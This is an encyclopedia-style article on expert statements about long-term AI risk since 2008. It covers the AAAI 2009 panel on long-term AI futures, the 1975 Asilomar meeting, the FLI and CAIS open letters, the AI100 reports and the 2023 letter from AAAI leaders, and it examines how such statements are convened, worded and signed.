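# Expert Statements on Long-Term AI Risk since 2008

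## Expert statements on AI risk and who issues them

Expert statements on long-term AI risk are documents in which AI researchers take a joint position on whether future AI could escape human control or endanger humanity. Some are reports by small panels, and others are a sentence or two signed by many people. Researchers have been producing them since 2008, and two of the best known seem to disagree. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a membership society of AI researchers, was sceptical overall that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, according to its chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). In 2023 the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear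 war.

Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, also signed the 2023 statement. AI had changed a great deal in between, and some people may have changed their minds. But the two groups also faced different questions. The panel judged how likely certain outcomes were, while the signatories endorsed a priority, and someone can think an outcome unlikely and still want governments to guard against it. The panel's 25 researchers were commissioned by their society's president and deliberated for months, whereas a non-profit wrote the one-sentence 2023 statement and collected signatures for it. Neither text is much use as a measure of the field's opinion unless the reader knows who asked, whom they asked, and what happened to those who disagreed.

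### The basic terms

Long-term risk is the possibility that future AI, more capable than today's, causes very large or irreversible harm. One way this could happen is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. In September 2024, three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a dozen other scientists signed a letter warning that either loss of control or malicious use of AI could lead to catastrophe (Fortune, 2024). Extinction is a narrower category still, because a person could expect humans to lose control of AI without expecting everyone to die.

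An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. When AAAI convened its panel in 2008, it cited the statistician I. J. Good on this idea, along with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a coming "singularity". The argument assumes that AI can become better than people at designing AI. The process then runs away only if each round of improvement speeds up the next by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies.

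Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. AAAI's 2008 brief used a looser idea, "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions", which a machine could reach in some respects and not in others. Superintelligence would go further, far exceeding the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as a system that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In an article about that statement, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, Nolan (2025) described a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. These two descriptions may set different thresholds, since a machine could outperform every individual at every task and still fall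 short of what eight billion people can do together.

### Professional societies and non-profits

AAAI is a professional society founded in 1979. Its members pay dues, and its bylaws give each regular member one vote and student members none. The members elect twelve councillors to three-year terms on an executive council, which holds all the society's corporate powers, including the power to appoint committees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a council of 16 members, according to ACM's *About Governance*, and its president, vice president and secretary/treasurer are elected. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is far larger, with more than 500,000 members (IEEE, 2025). It also holds contested elections, and announced that Jill Gostin had beaten David Alan Koehler to become president-elect for 2026.

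AAAI is also a non-profit corporation, but it differs from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in having an electorate. FLI, which dates from 2014, describes itself in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) as a think tank with more than 35 full-time staff. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the organisation's mission as reducing large-scale risk from AI through research, field-building and advocacy. Each organisation speaks for itself and gathers names when it wants to show that others agree. AI researchers did not elect either one to represent them, and they cannot vote out the people who wrote a text they dislike.

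A society's report does not represent its members' opinion just because they elected its leaders. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled commissioning the 2009 panel while he was president of AAAI. A member who thought the panel was wrong could vote for different councillors at the next election, which is a real check on the leadership but a slow and imprecise one.

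Professional societies sometimes issue signed letters as well as convening panels. BCS, the United Kingdom's Chartered Institute for IT, wrote and circulated one in July 2023, and its chief executive said the letter showed that the tech community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", as Fortune (2023) reported. Some people are also involved with both kinds of organisation. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, signed FLI's 2015 open letter on research priorities, as did Horvitz, whom the Future of Life Institute listed as a former AAAI president. AAAI's magazine then printed the letter. According to an editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed it, "including many AAAI Fellows". This support gave the letter standing among researchers, but AAAI did not adopt it as a position.

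### How a group reaches a joint text

When a society or institution appoints a panel, it decides which opinions are represented, and whoever writes the report decides how to describe disagreements. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall" scepticism and what "some panelists" recommended, without giving names or counts. Unlike someone who signs a statement, a dissenter on such a panel has months to persuade colleagues, but readers may never learn who dissented or how many did.

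Researchers can instead agree on an agenda, a list of problems that deserve work, as groups did in 2015 and again in 2025. This is much easier for a sceptic to accept, because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion very improbable can still want better methods for checking what a complex program will do. The 2009 panel took more or less that position. An agenda leaves out disagreement about likelihood, so it is a poor guide to what its supporters expect to happen.

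Conference organisers can put proposals to a vote and keep only those that a set share of participants support. FLI did this in 2017 with a threshold of 90 per cent, and 23 principles passed. This gives dissenters some power, because among 150 participants, 16 can block a proposal by withholding support. If only 15 do so, the proposal passes and the published list does not record their objection. A high threshold probably affects the drafting too, because organisers who need 90 per cent support will tend to favour wording that few could object to. The vote also does not measure the views of researchers whom the organisers did not invite.

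A signature statement is a fixed text that people endorse by adding their names. Most signatories have no say in the wording. People who disagree don't sign, so the list of names doesn't distinguish them from people who never heard of the statement. CAIS gave slightly more information in its 2023 press release, which notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Short statements tend to attract more signatures because each contestable phrase puts some people off. According to an article carried by techyes, the drafters cut the 2023 text to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible.

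Checks on signatures mostly verify identity. CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute uses email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its own data team. These checks can establish that a person exists and meant to sign, but not that the person knows anything about AI. A list of names also doesn't show how many people saw the text, so ten thousand signatures could come from most of them or from a small fraction.

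### The 1975 meeting at Asilomar

AAAI's 2009 panel and FLI's 2017 conference both met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, that became well known because of a meeting of biologists.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The historian Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared a cancer-causing gene could spread through the population and urged Berg to stop the work. Methods for making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, then improved quickly. In mid-1974 a group of American scientists that included Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Berg (2004) writes in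 *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many colleagues were dismayed, but all of them observed it.

Participants at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, held on 24–27 February 1975, had to decide whether to lift the moratorium, and on what conditions. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 invited participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants debated it section by section, proposed changes to the wording and voted by show of hands. The committee then revised the text to reflect the votes and later written comments. Participants disagreed, especially about how large the risks were, but an overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to go ahead under containment, using physical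 barriers and safer host organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded.

Berg considered the meeting a success because scientists had won public trust by raising the alarm about their own work in front of reporters. By 2004 researchers had run hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Berg wrote that by then the overwhelming assessment was that those who had seen no risk were right, and he did not claim that containment had averted a disaster. The meeting is therefore admired for an orderly response to a danger that turned out to be small or absent, and it offers little evidence about how well the same procedure would work against a large one.

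Critics have objected to both the guest list and the agenda. The participants discussed laboratory safety and set aside biological warfare, gene therapy and the wider ethics of genetic engineering. Berg defended this choice on the ground that those matters were still far off. Yi adds that money was already involved, since Stanford had filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, three months before the meeting. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) make the same criticism of FLI's conference, arguing that the people who build a technology again set the terms on which everyone else may discuss it. Berg himself doubted that the model would work for disputes in which economic self-interest had taken hold.

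Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and only then for its symbolism. They hoped for a report as crisp as the biologists' had been, but pointed out that the two situations had little in common. The biologists were in the middle of a moratorium on a fast-moving technique, while AI researchers in 2009 openly found their own progress a bit disappointing. The biologists' conclusions also reached a funder that could attach conditions to grants, whereas FLI's 2017 principles were voluntary.

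### The main statements from 2009 to 2026

| Date | Statement | Convener or issuer | Form | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Interim report on long-term AI futures | AAAI's president | Appointed panel | 25 panel members |
| January 2015 | Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI | FLI | Agreed agenda with an open letter | More than 70 first signatories, later 11,251 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | FLI | Vote with a 90 per cent threshold, then signatures | About 150 participants, later 5,720 signatories |
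| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | FLI | Signatures | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | CAIS | Signatures | Hundreds at release |
| September 2024 | Letter on safeguards for advanced AI | Senior scientists from several countries | Signatures | Three Turing Award winners and a dozen others |
| 2025 | Future of AI research | AAAI's president | Appointed panel | Panel of AI researchers |
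| 2025 | Singapore Consensus on AI safety research | Conference in Singapore | Agreed agenda | Conference participants |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | FLI | Signatures | 71,390 or 134,015 |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier AI companies | Signatures | 1,171 |

In the last column, the totals for the 2015 and 2017 texts and the pause letter come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* and include everyone who signed after release. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported that just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the 2015 letter by 11 January of that year, so most people in the larger total signed when the letter was already famous. The figure of "hundreds" for the 2023 extinction statement comes from the Los Angeles Times (2023) on the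 day of its release.

Sources disagree on two of the counts. Blue and Hogan put attendance at the 2017 conference above 1,000, but IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director took part, gives 150, which fits an invitation-only meeting much better. The superintelligence statement's own website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another FLI page shows 134,015. A later date or a different way of counting could explain the gap. Most of the signatories cannot be AI experts on either count, so the names near the top of the list matter more than the total as evidence of expert opinion.

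Signed statements have since spread well beyond researchers. In March 2026, teachers' and actors' unions and religious groups joined FLI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which is better read as a coalition platform than as an expert statement. *Pacing the Frontier*, four months later, by contrast described its signatories by where they work, so readers can at least ask what share of those companies' staff signed.

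## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the study in 2008 as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. He was responding more to what people outside the field were saying about AI than to recent advances in it. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that technologists were becoming more vocal about intelligent machines and that AAAI would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment". The technologists' ideas reminded him of the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

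Grosz and Stone, who both sat on the panel, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a "largely field-internal reflection". His terms of reference were more ambitious. Horvitz and Selman's panel was to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence in various ways. It was to review and respond to concerns about losing control of such machines. It also had to look at economic, legal and ethical problems, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines for their own work or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

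The panel was also supposed to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". This wording leaves open whether the anxieties are justified, but it combines finding that out with addressing people's anxiety. These two tasks can conflict, because a panel that hopes to reassure the public has some reason to want the worry to be groundless.

### Members and absentees

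AAAI listed 25 panel members. Horvitz and Selman chaired the panel, David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz each led a subgroup, and Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Edwina Rissland later helped present the findings. The other 16 members were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Andrew Ng, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman.

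*Smart machines* (Campbell 2009), in New Scientist, reports that the members started talking by telephone in mid-2008. After several months of calls and emails, they met in private for a weekend at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009. The New York Times gives 25 February, but that was a Wednesday, so AAAI is almost certainly right. A photo caption in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 19 attendees. It does not include Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth or Stone, some or all of whom may have taken part only remotely.

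Campbell described the panel as a mixture of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars. The chairs called it a group of "thoughtful computer scientists", which fits the list of members better. Boden had written widely on the philosophy of mind and Rissland worked on legal reasoning, but the panel recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and lawyers, which suggests that members thought it lacked them.

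No outside proponent of the risk took part. Vernor Vinge was not a member, although Horvitz had cited his writing on the singularity in the terms of reference. Neither was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had done most to popularise the idea, nor Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both published on the danger by then, were not members either. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at the event. They had just published a book on machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into software. The panel did go on to review work on rules for autonomous systems, a closely related subject.

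People who took a runaway process more seriously had their own event that year. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* listed a workshop on what would follow if someone built a general-purpose AI. The speakers included the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Hugo de Garis and J. Storrs Hall were to debate "Artilect War or Utopia?", and the workshop also included a discussion of "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence. None of these speakers sat on AAAI's panel.

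However, one panel member, David McAllester of the computer science institute TTI-Chicago, did expect an intelligence explosion. He chaired the subgroup on control. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in *The Singularity* (2009). According to Fortnow, McAllester called it the "AI Chain Reaction" and wouldn't give a date, but thought it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow thought it never would, because he believed that people reason in ways no computer can.

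### What each subgroup wanted researchers to do

McAllester's subgroup covered pace, concerns and control. Its members examined popular hopes and fears about AI and complained that the public, novelists and futurists dwell on extreme outcomes and overlook the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. Their main research proposal was for better "methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a program in this sense means establishing, ideally by proof, that it will stay within certain limits whatever it encounters. Testing alone can't establish this, because it covers only the cases tried. Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish its kinds, so that the field could learn how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

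In *Reflections and Framing*, a memo for the hundred-year study of AI that grew out of the panel, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the panel's work on verification included reviewing methods that could be seen as formal versions of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep robots obedient and harmless in Asimov's stories. He thought there was still much to do with theorem proving, decision theory and program verification. He considered unforeseen situations the hard part, and asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and turn to a person for help.

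Milind Tambe's subgroup had the original title "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". By the time of the interim report the chairs were calling it the subgroup on shorter-term challenges, and they gave no timings for anything. Its members wanted:

- more work on using AI to protect people's privacy;
- systems that collaborate with people, including smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control;
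- machines that can explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are;
- research in security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection, to prepare for malicious uses of AI.

David Waltz's subgroup, on ethics and law, discussed systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or targeting a weapon, and who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. Members also worried about machines that appear to care for people while feeling nothing. They proposed more research on these issues, and Horvitz was still promoting the psychological research at the end of the year. In the Bend Bulletin's *Haywire robots no longer just plot devices* (2009), he described how a robot the size of a washing machine nearly knocked him over in a hospital lift, and said the panel would recommend studying how people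 react to robots.

Most of this agenda would have been uncontroversial among AI researchers, whatever they thought about superintelligence. The verification proposal is the exception, because someone who feared losing control of AI would have asked for much the same thing. The chairs justified it only by the need "to minimize unexpected outcomes".

### How the interim report words its scepticism

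Horvitz and Selman published their interim report under their own names in August 2009. In a sentence that people have quoted ever since, they reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a coming singularity, and about the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

The sentence includes no names or counts, and the chairs mention no vote and attached no minority report. "Overall" could therefore describe a panel that split 24 to 1 or one that split 15 to 10. Elsewhere Horvitz and Selman attribute views to "some panelists", "the group" or a "shared sense", and it isn't always clear whether "the group" means all 25 people or only McAllester's subgroup. They also never say that the members approved the text. It is safest to read the text as the two chairs' summary of what they had heard.

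They set no time limit either. Doubting that an intelligence explosion will happen within 30 years has different consequences for what to do now than doubting that it will ever happen. The qualifier "large-scale" leaves room for smaller losses of control, which Waltz's subgroup was in effect discussing when it asked about liability for unforeseen behaviour. The chairs also grouped Kurzweil's utopia with stories about robot uprisings as "radical" views, on the ground that both involve losing control of machines, so a panelist who thought utopia absurd but catastrophe only improbable would have had no way to show it.

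The panel's proposed message to the public was firmer than its findings. The group suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and directing attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on. In the preceding paragraph, however, some panelists called for technical work to produce a usable definition of an intelligence explosion and then estimate how likely one is. These positions would be compatible if the reassurance covered only the near future, but the chairs did not limit it that way. The public would therefore have heard a conclusion about the long run that some panelists regarded as a research problem.

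Horvitz's 2014 memo gives a reason for reassuring people. He worried that anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or stop important AI research. That concern is legitimate, and he argued that delays in using good AI systems, particularly in healthcare, were already causing deaths. But it also gives AI researchers a reason to want the public calm, which matters because they were the only people assessing the danger.

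Later summaries make the panel sound more divided. When Horvitz reviewed its findings in a December 2016 talk, his first long-term item was "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", with no mention of overall scepticism. Grosz, presenting Horvitz's hundred-year study the year before, likewise spoke of differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control. Both also listed a finding that does not appear in the interim report, that technical surprises might cause a jump in what AI can do. Grosz gave deep learning as an example. The panel may well have discussed such surprises in 2009, but the published record is not detailed enough for an outsider to separate what members thought then from what they had noticed by 2015.

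### The evidence for the scepticism

Horvitz and Selman give no argument for it and cite no forecast, survey or technical result. Participants "reviewed prior writings and thinking" on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs do not identify the writings or explain what the panel found wrong with them. The terms of reference point to Vinge and Good, and the interim report mentions Kurzweil and Asimov, so the panel may have reviewed work by these four.

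The panel might have doubted that machines would soon design AI better than people, or that the improvements would compound. The closest thing to a recorded reason comes from Campbell, who wrote that most members doubted there would be an explosion in the foreseeable future because no existing project could lead to systems capable of improving themselves. This is a fair point about the years just after 2009, but it has little bearing on the later decades that a panel on "long-term AI futures" was supposed to consider, and none on whether self-improvement would run away once it began.

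The chairs mention the field's disappointment with its own progress only to explain why their meeting was less urgent than the biologists', but it may still have influenced members. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk, that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had struck people as "too alarmist".

The panel treated malicious AI differently. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case of anyone using AI to build malware that learns about its victims, but they wanted research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University explained the reasoning to Campbell: "If we could do it, they could." So the panel was willing to prepare for a danger with no known cases, provided its members could see how to cause it with existing techniques. This rule is sensible for setting next year's research budget, but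 applied to the distant future it will nearly always lead to reassuring conclusions, since hardly anyone can see how to build a technology that is decades away.

### The conference briefing and the New York Times

Panel members first presented their findings in public on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists a one-hour session with Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six speakers, Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. Two of the three subgroup chairs spoke, but the third, McAllester, was not on the programme, perhaps because he was busy. The audience therefore did not hear from the member most likely to disagree with the panel about an intelligence explosion.

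Campbell's article is the fullest account of what the speakers told the conference, and includes details missing from the interim report. The panel agreed unanimously that human-level AI, meaning a system with expertise across a range of domains, is possible in principle, but members' estimates of when it might be achieved ranged from 20 years to 1,000. Dietterich pointed out that most researchers weren't trying to build such a system, and were working on "idiot-savants" that do one narrow thing well. He thought that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries". Horvitz warned that researchers were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for anyone to understand.

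Publishing the range of estimates would have been useful, because it shows that the panel's scepticism about an explosion did not depend on agreement that human-level AI was far off. At least one member thought it might be only two decades away. The range also shows that the word "overall" can cover quite different views among members.

The New York Times ran its story ten days after the briefing, before the interim report came out. John Markoff's article opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" who were debating whether to limit some research. A photograph of a robot plugging itself into the wall carried the caption "Servant now, master later?" A few weeks later, Horvitz and Selman wrote of the panel's "deep enthusiasm and optimism".

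| Subject | IJCAI briefing, as Campbell reported it | New York Times, 25 July | Interim report, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Possible in principle, 20 to 1,000 years away | A long way off | No estimate |
| Runaway or superhuman AI | Possible in theory, but most members doubted an explosion in the foreseeable future | Researchers generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" | Overall scepticism, no time frame |
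| Criminal use | A phone virus that learns to impersonate its victim | Fake voices, mining of phone data | Malware that learns about people over time |
| Autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | Robots that kill autonomously are here or will be soon | Weapon targeting, as one example of a high-stakes decision |
| Jobs | Not mentioned | AI may destroy a widening range of jobs | Not mentioned |
| Limits on research | Not mentioned | Under debate, and some work might belong in a high-security laboratory | Not mentioned |

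Markoff's article had an alarming headline, but he reported the panel's doubts about superintelligence, some way down, and much of his alarm concerned nearer problems. Horvitz had included economic effects and research guidelines in the terms of reference, so Markoff wasn't inventing topics to sensationalise the meeting. Either the panel discussed jobs and research limits and the chairs left them out of a short interim report, or individual members raised them with Markoff. Mitchell told the Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI, thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the data that companies and others collect about people's lives. He did not say that he now expected a singularity.

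Fortnow thought the Times story read a bit like bad science fiction. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) made the opposite complaint, that the panel seemed to be avoiding superhuman AI in favour of near-term issues, so the conference didn't sound very interesting. Two weeks later the blogger found the terms of reference on AAAI's website, saw that they were more ambitious than Markoff's article had suggested, and said he was impressed. Markoff wrote in the comments that he had learned about Good's intelligence explosion from interviewing Horvitz, so the singularity was in the story partly because AAAI's president had talked about it.

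### The missing final report

It seems clear that AAAI never published a final report from the panel. The Times said one would appear "later this year". In August, Horvitz and Selman wrote in their interim report that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and in December the Bend Bulletin told readers to expect one in 2010. A 2012 collection of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report with the statement that the final report had not yet been issued unchanged. AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the interim report, now labelled simply "Report from the Panel Chairs", and the slides from the IJCAI briefing. In 2018, Grosz and Stone directed readers to the same page for the panel's findings.

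This was awkward because the panel's advice about outreach had recommended "sharing the rationale" for scientists' comfort, and the full report was the natural place to share it. People who worried about AI risk looked for the rationale and complained that they could find nothing the panel had released to justify its view. Their complaint was reasonable, because a reader who is told only that experts are comfortable can't check whether the experts' reasons are good or still hold after the technology changes.

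One such reader emailed McAllester, who chaired the subgroup under whose heading the reassurance appears, to ask whether there had been any progress. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but he did not give the rationale the reader had asked for, and he disagreed with the reassurance. He himself thought that an AI chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." Horvitz was also less settled than the interim report might suggest. In one interview he compared a virtual receptionist turning into something that takes over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, then said that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity.

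Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the panel's reassurance. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He argued that the mind has a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. The panel had already agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, so this argument doesn't address their disagreement about timing. His stronger argument concerns which humans will control the machines, a question that promises of human control don't answer. Even if people never lose control, he wrote, the machines will serve their owners, and this could bring mass unemployment, the loss of privacy, and robot armies that keep dictators in power.

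Two outsiders commented on the panel's work in the 2012 collection. Vinge responded warmly and especially agreed about the value of better collaboration tools, which he considered the most important measure for a good outcome. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, read the interim report as expressing the field's disappointment at waiting so long for a breakthrough. He thought the breakthrough might still come fairly soon and that dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake.

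Horvitz never published the missing rationale, but he reopened the question in his 2014 memo. In a paragraph on loss of control, he asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise, and what research would help. He wrote that studies might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or might show how to make them less likely, and that either way "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

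## Later positions of AAAI and other professional societies

AAAI had little to revise formally after 2009, because Horvitz and Selman had published the panel's scepticism under their own names and the final report, which might have given it more standing, never appeared. But AAAI's leading members did change what they were willing to put in writing. Seven of the 2009 panelists signed an April 2023 letter by current and former AAAI leaders, seven sat on the society's 2025 panel on the future of AI research, and four did both. The 2023 letter did not mention loss of control. The 2025 panel treated it as an open research problem and no longer offered the public reassurance about it.

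### The One Hundred Year Study on AI

The most direct successor to the 2009 panel is Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Horvitz proposed it in early 2014 because he thought a one-time study could not deal with many of the questions the panelists had raised, and Stanford accepted the proposal that June. A rotating Standing Committee recruits a new Study Panel every five years, and each panel works for about a year and publishes a report. The committee may also write the panel's terms of reference, so it can choose both the experts and the questions, much as AAAI's president did in 2008.

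AI100 draws its committee from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields. Sheila McIlraith, who was on the 2009 panel, now chairs it. AI100 has no members who could vote the committee out, so it is a weaker guide to the profession's opinion than even an AAAI panel. Its advantage is that successive panels answer the same standing questions, so a reader can compare their answers and see which expectations failed.

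Horvitz's founding memo lists 18 topics, including loss of control. He expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns "some have voiced" about it. He also wanted to know how well researchers had predicted AI's progress.

Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first Study Panel, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Five of its 17 members had served on the AAAI panel. The Standing Committee had asked the Study Panel to concentrate on life in a typical North American city in 2030, so it wrote about topics such as transport, healthcare, policing and jobs. It discussed long-term risk only briefly. It found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own or was likely to do so in the near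 future.

The later panel's finding of no imminent threat is narrower than the 2009 panel's scepticism, which had no time limit, and easier to defend. "Imminent" excludes anything decades away, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 could have signed it. The committee had largely determined the finding by choosing 2030 as the horizon, so it should not count as a second expert judgment against the possibility of losing control of AI.

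The second panel, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in 2021. The committee had recruited more widely, and the 17 members included scholars of law, philosophy and sociology. Only one, Craig Boutilier, had been on the 2009 panel. Littman described a shift in public conversation from excitement about AI to concern about whether people would use it fairly and ethically, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). In *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, Stanford HAI, which runs AI100, also emphasised everyday applications and the ways people were abusing them. The panel was much more worried than its predecessor, but the dangers it considered most pressing were harms that had already begun, namely disinformation,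 discrimination and misplaced faith in technical fixes.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the third panel, which published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. The panel had 12 members, including Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Three other members, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan, worked in Germany (idw, 2026, *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat*).

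One of the panel's 12 main conclusions is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The full list, in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, does not mention loss of control or extinction. It comes closest on cybersecurity, which the panel considered a major area for human abuse of AI and a possible area in which powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. This is notable given what Stone's panel had thought ten years earlier, but the panel gave no probability of catastrophe in its conclusions.

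The third panel also checked its predecessor's predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for a talk by Wooldridge, describes the panel as asking why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would take the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Scaling means building models with ever more computing power and data. The underestimate matters for all expert statements about long-term risk because they usually rely on some expectation about how quickly AI will improve. Wooldridge's panel concluded that if the current pace continues, people should expect the next five years to surprise them just as much. The panelists also warned that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it".

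### The AAAI leaders' letter of April 2023

On 22 March 2023, FLI published a letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In April, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published their own letter, *Working Together on Our Future with AI*. They didn't mention a pause or FLI, but they wrote that they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field", which reads like a comment on FLI's letter.

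Francesca Rossi of IBM signed as AAAI's president and Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon as president-elect. The other 17 signatories were former presidents, going back to Ed Feigenbaum, who held the office in 1980–81. Every living former president signed, including everyone who had held the office since 1999. The earlier presidents missing from the list, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, had died.

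The statement is not an AAAI position. The signatories wrote "as researchers who have served in leadership positions", and AAAI published the text with a note that the opinions were theirs and not necessarily those of their institutions. They also urged "the AAAI and its members" to do more on safety and ethics, which suggests that they were not writing on the society's behalf. Members had elected them to run the society, but this did not authorise them to speak for it about AI risk, in some cases decades after their terms ended.

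The signatories named five concerns:

- AI systems can make errors;
- they can give biased recommendations;
- they can threaten privacy;
- they can give bad actors new tools;
- they can affect jobs.

They did not mention AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. They referred to the more distant future only when they asked for more work on "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI". They thought that researchers were already working hard on the problems and that AI itself could sometimes supply "trusted oversight and guardrails". Using AI this way is reasonable for catching a biased recommendation, but much less reassuring if the worry is that people will lose control of AI, because the overseer may have the same fault as the system it oversees.

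The letter does not show why extinction was omitted. Horvitz signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk the following month, so at least one signatory took the subject seriously enough to call it a global priority. A text that 19 people with differing views must all accept tends to leave out the points on which they disagree. Several of them may also have thought extinction too remote to mention. In either case, the letter does not repeat the 2009 scepticism.

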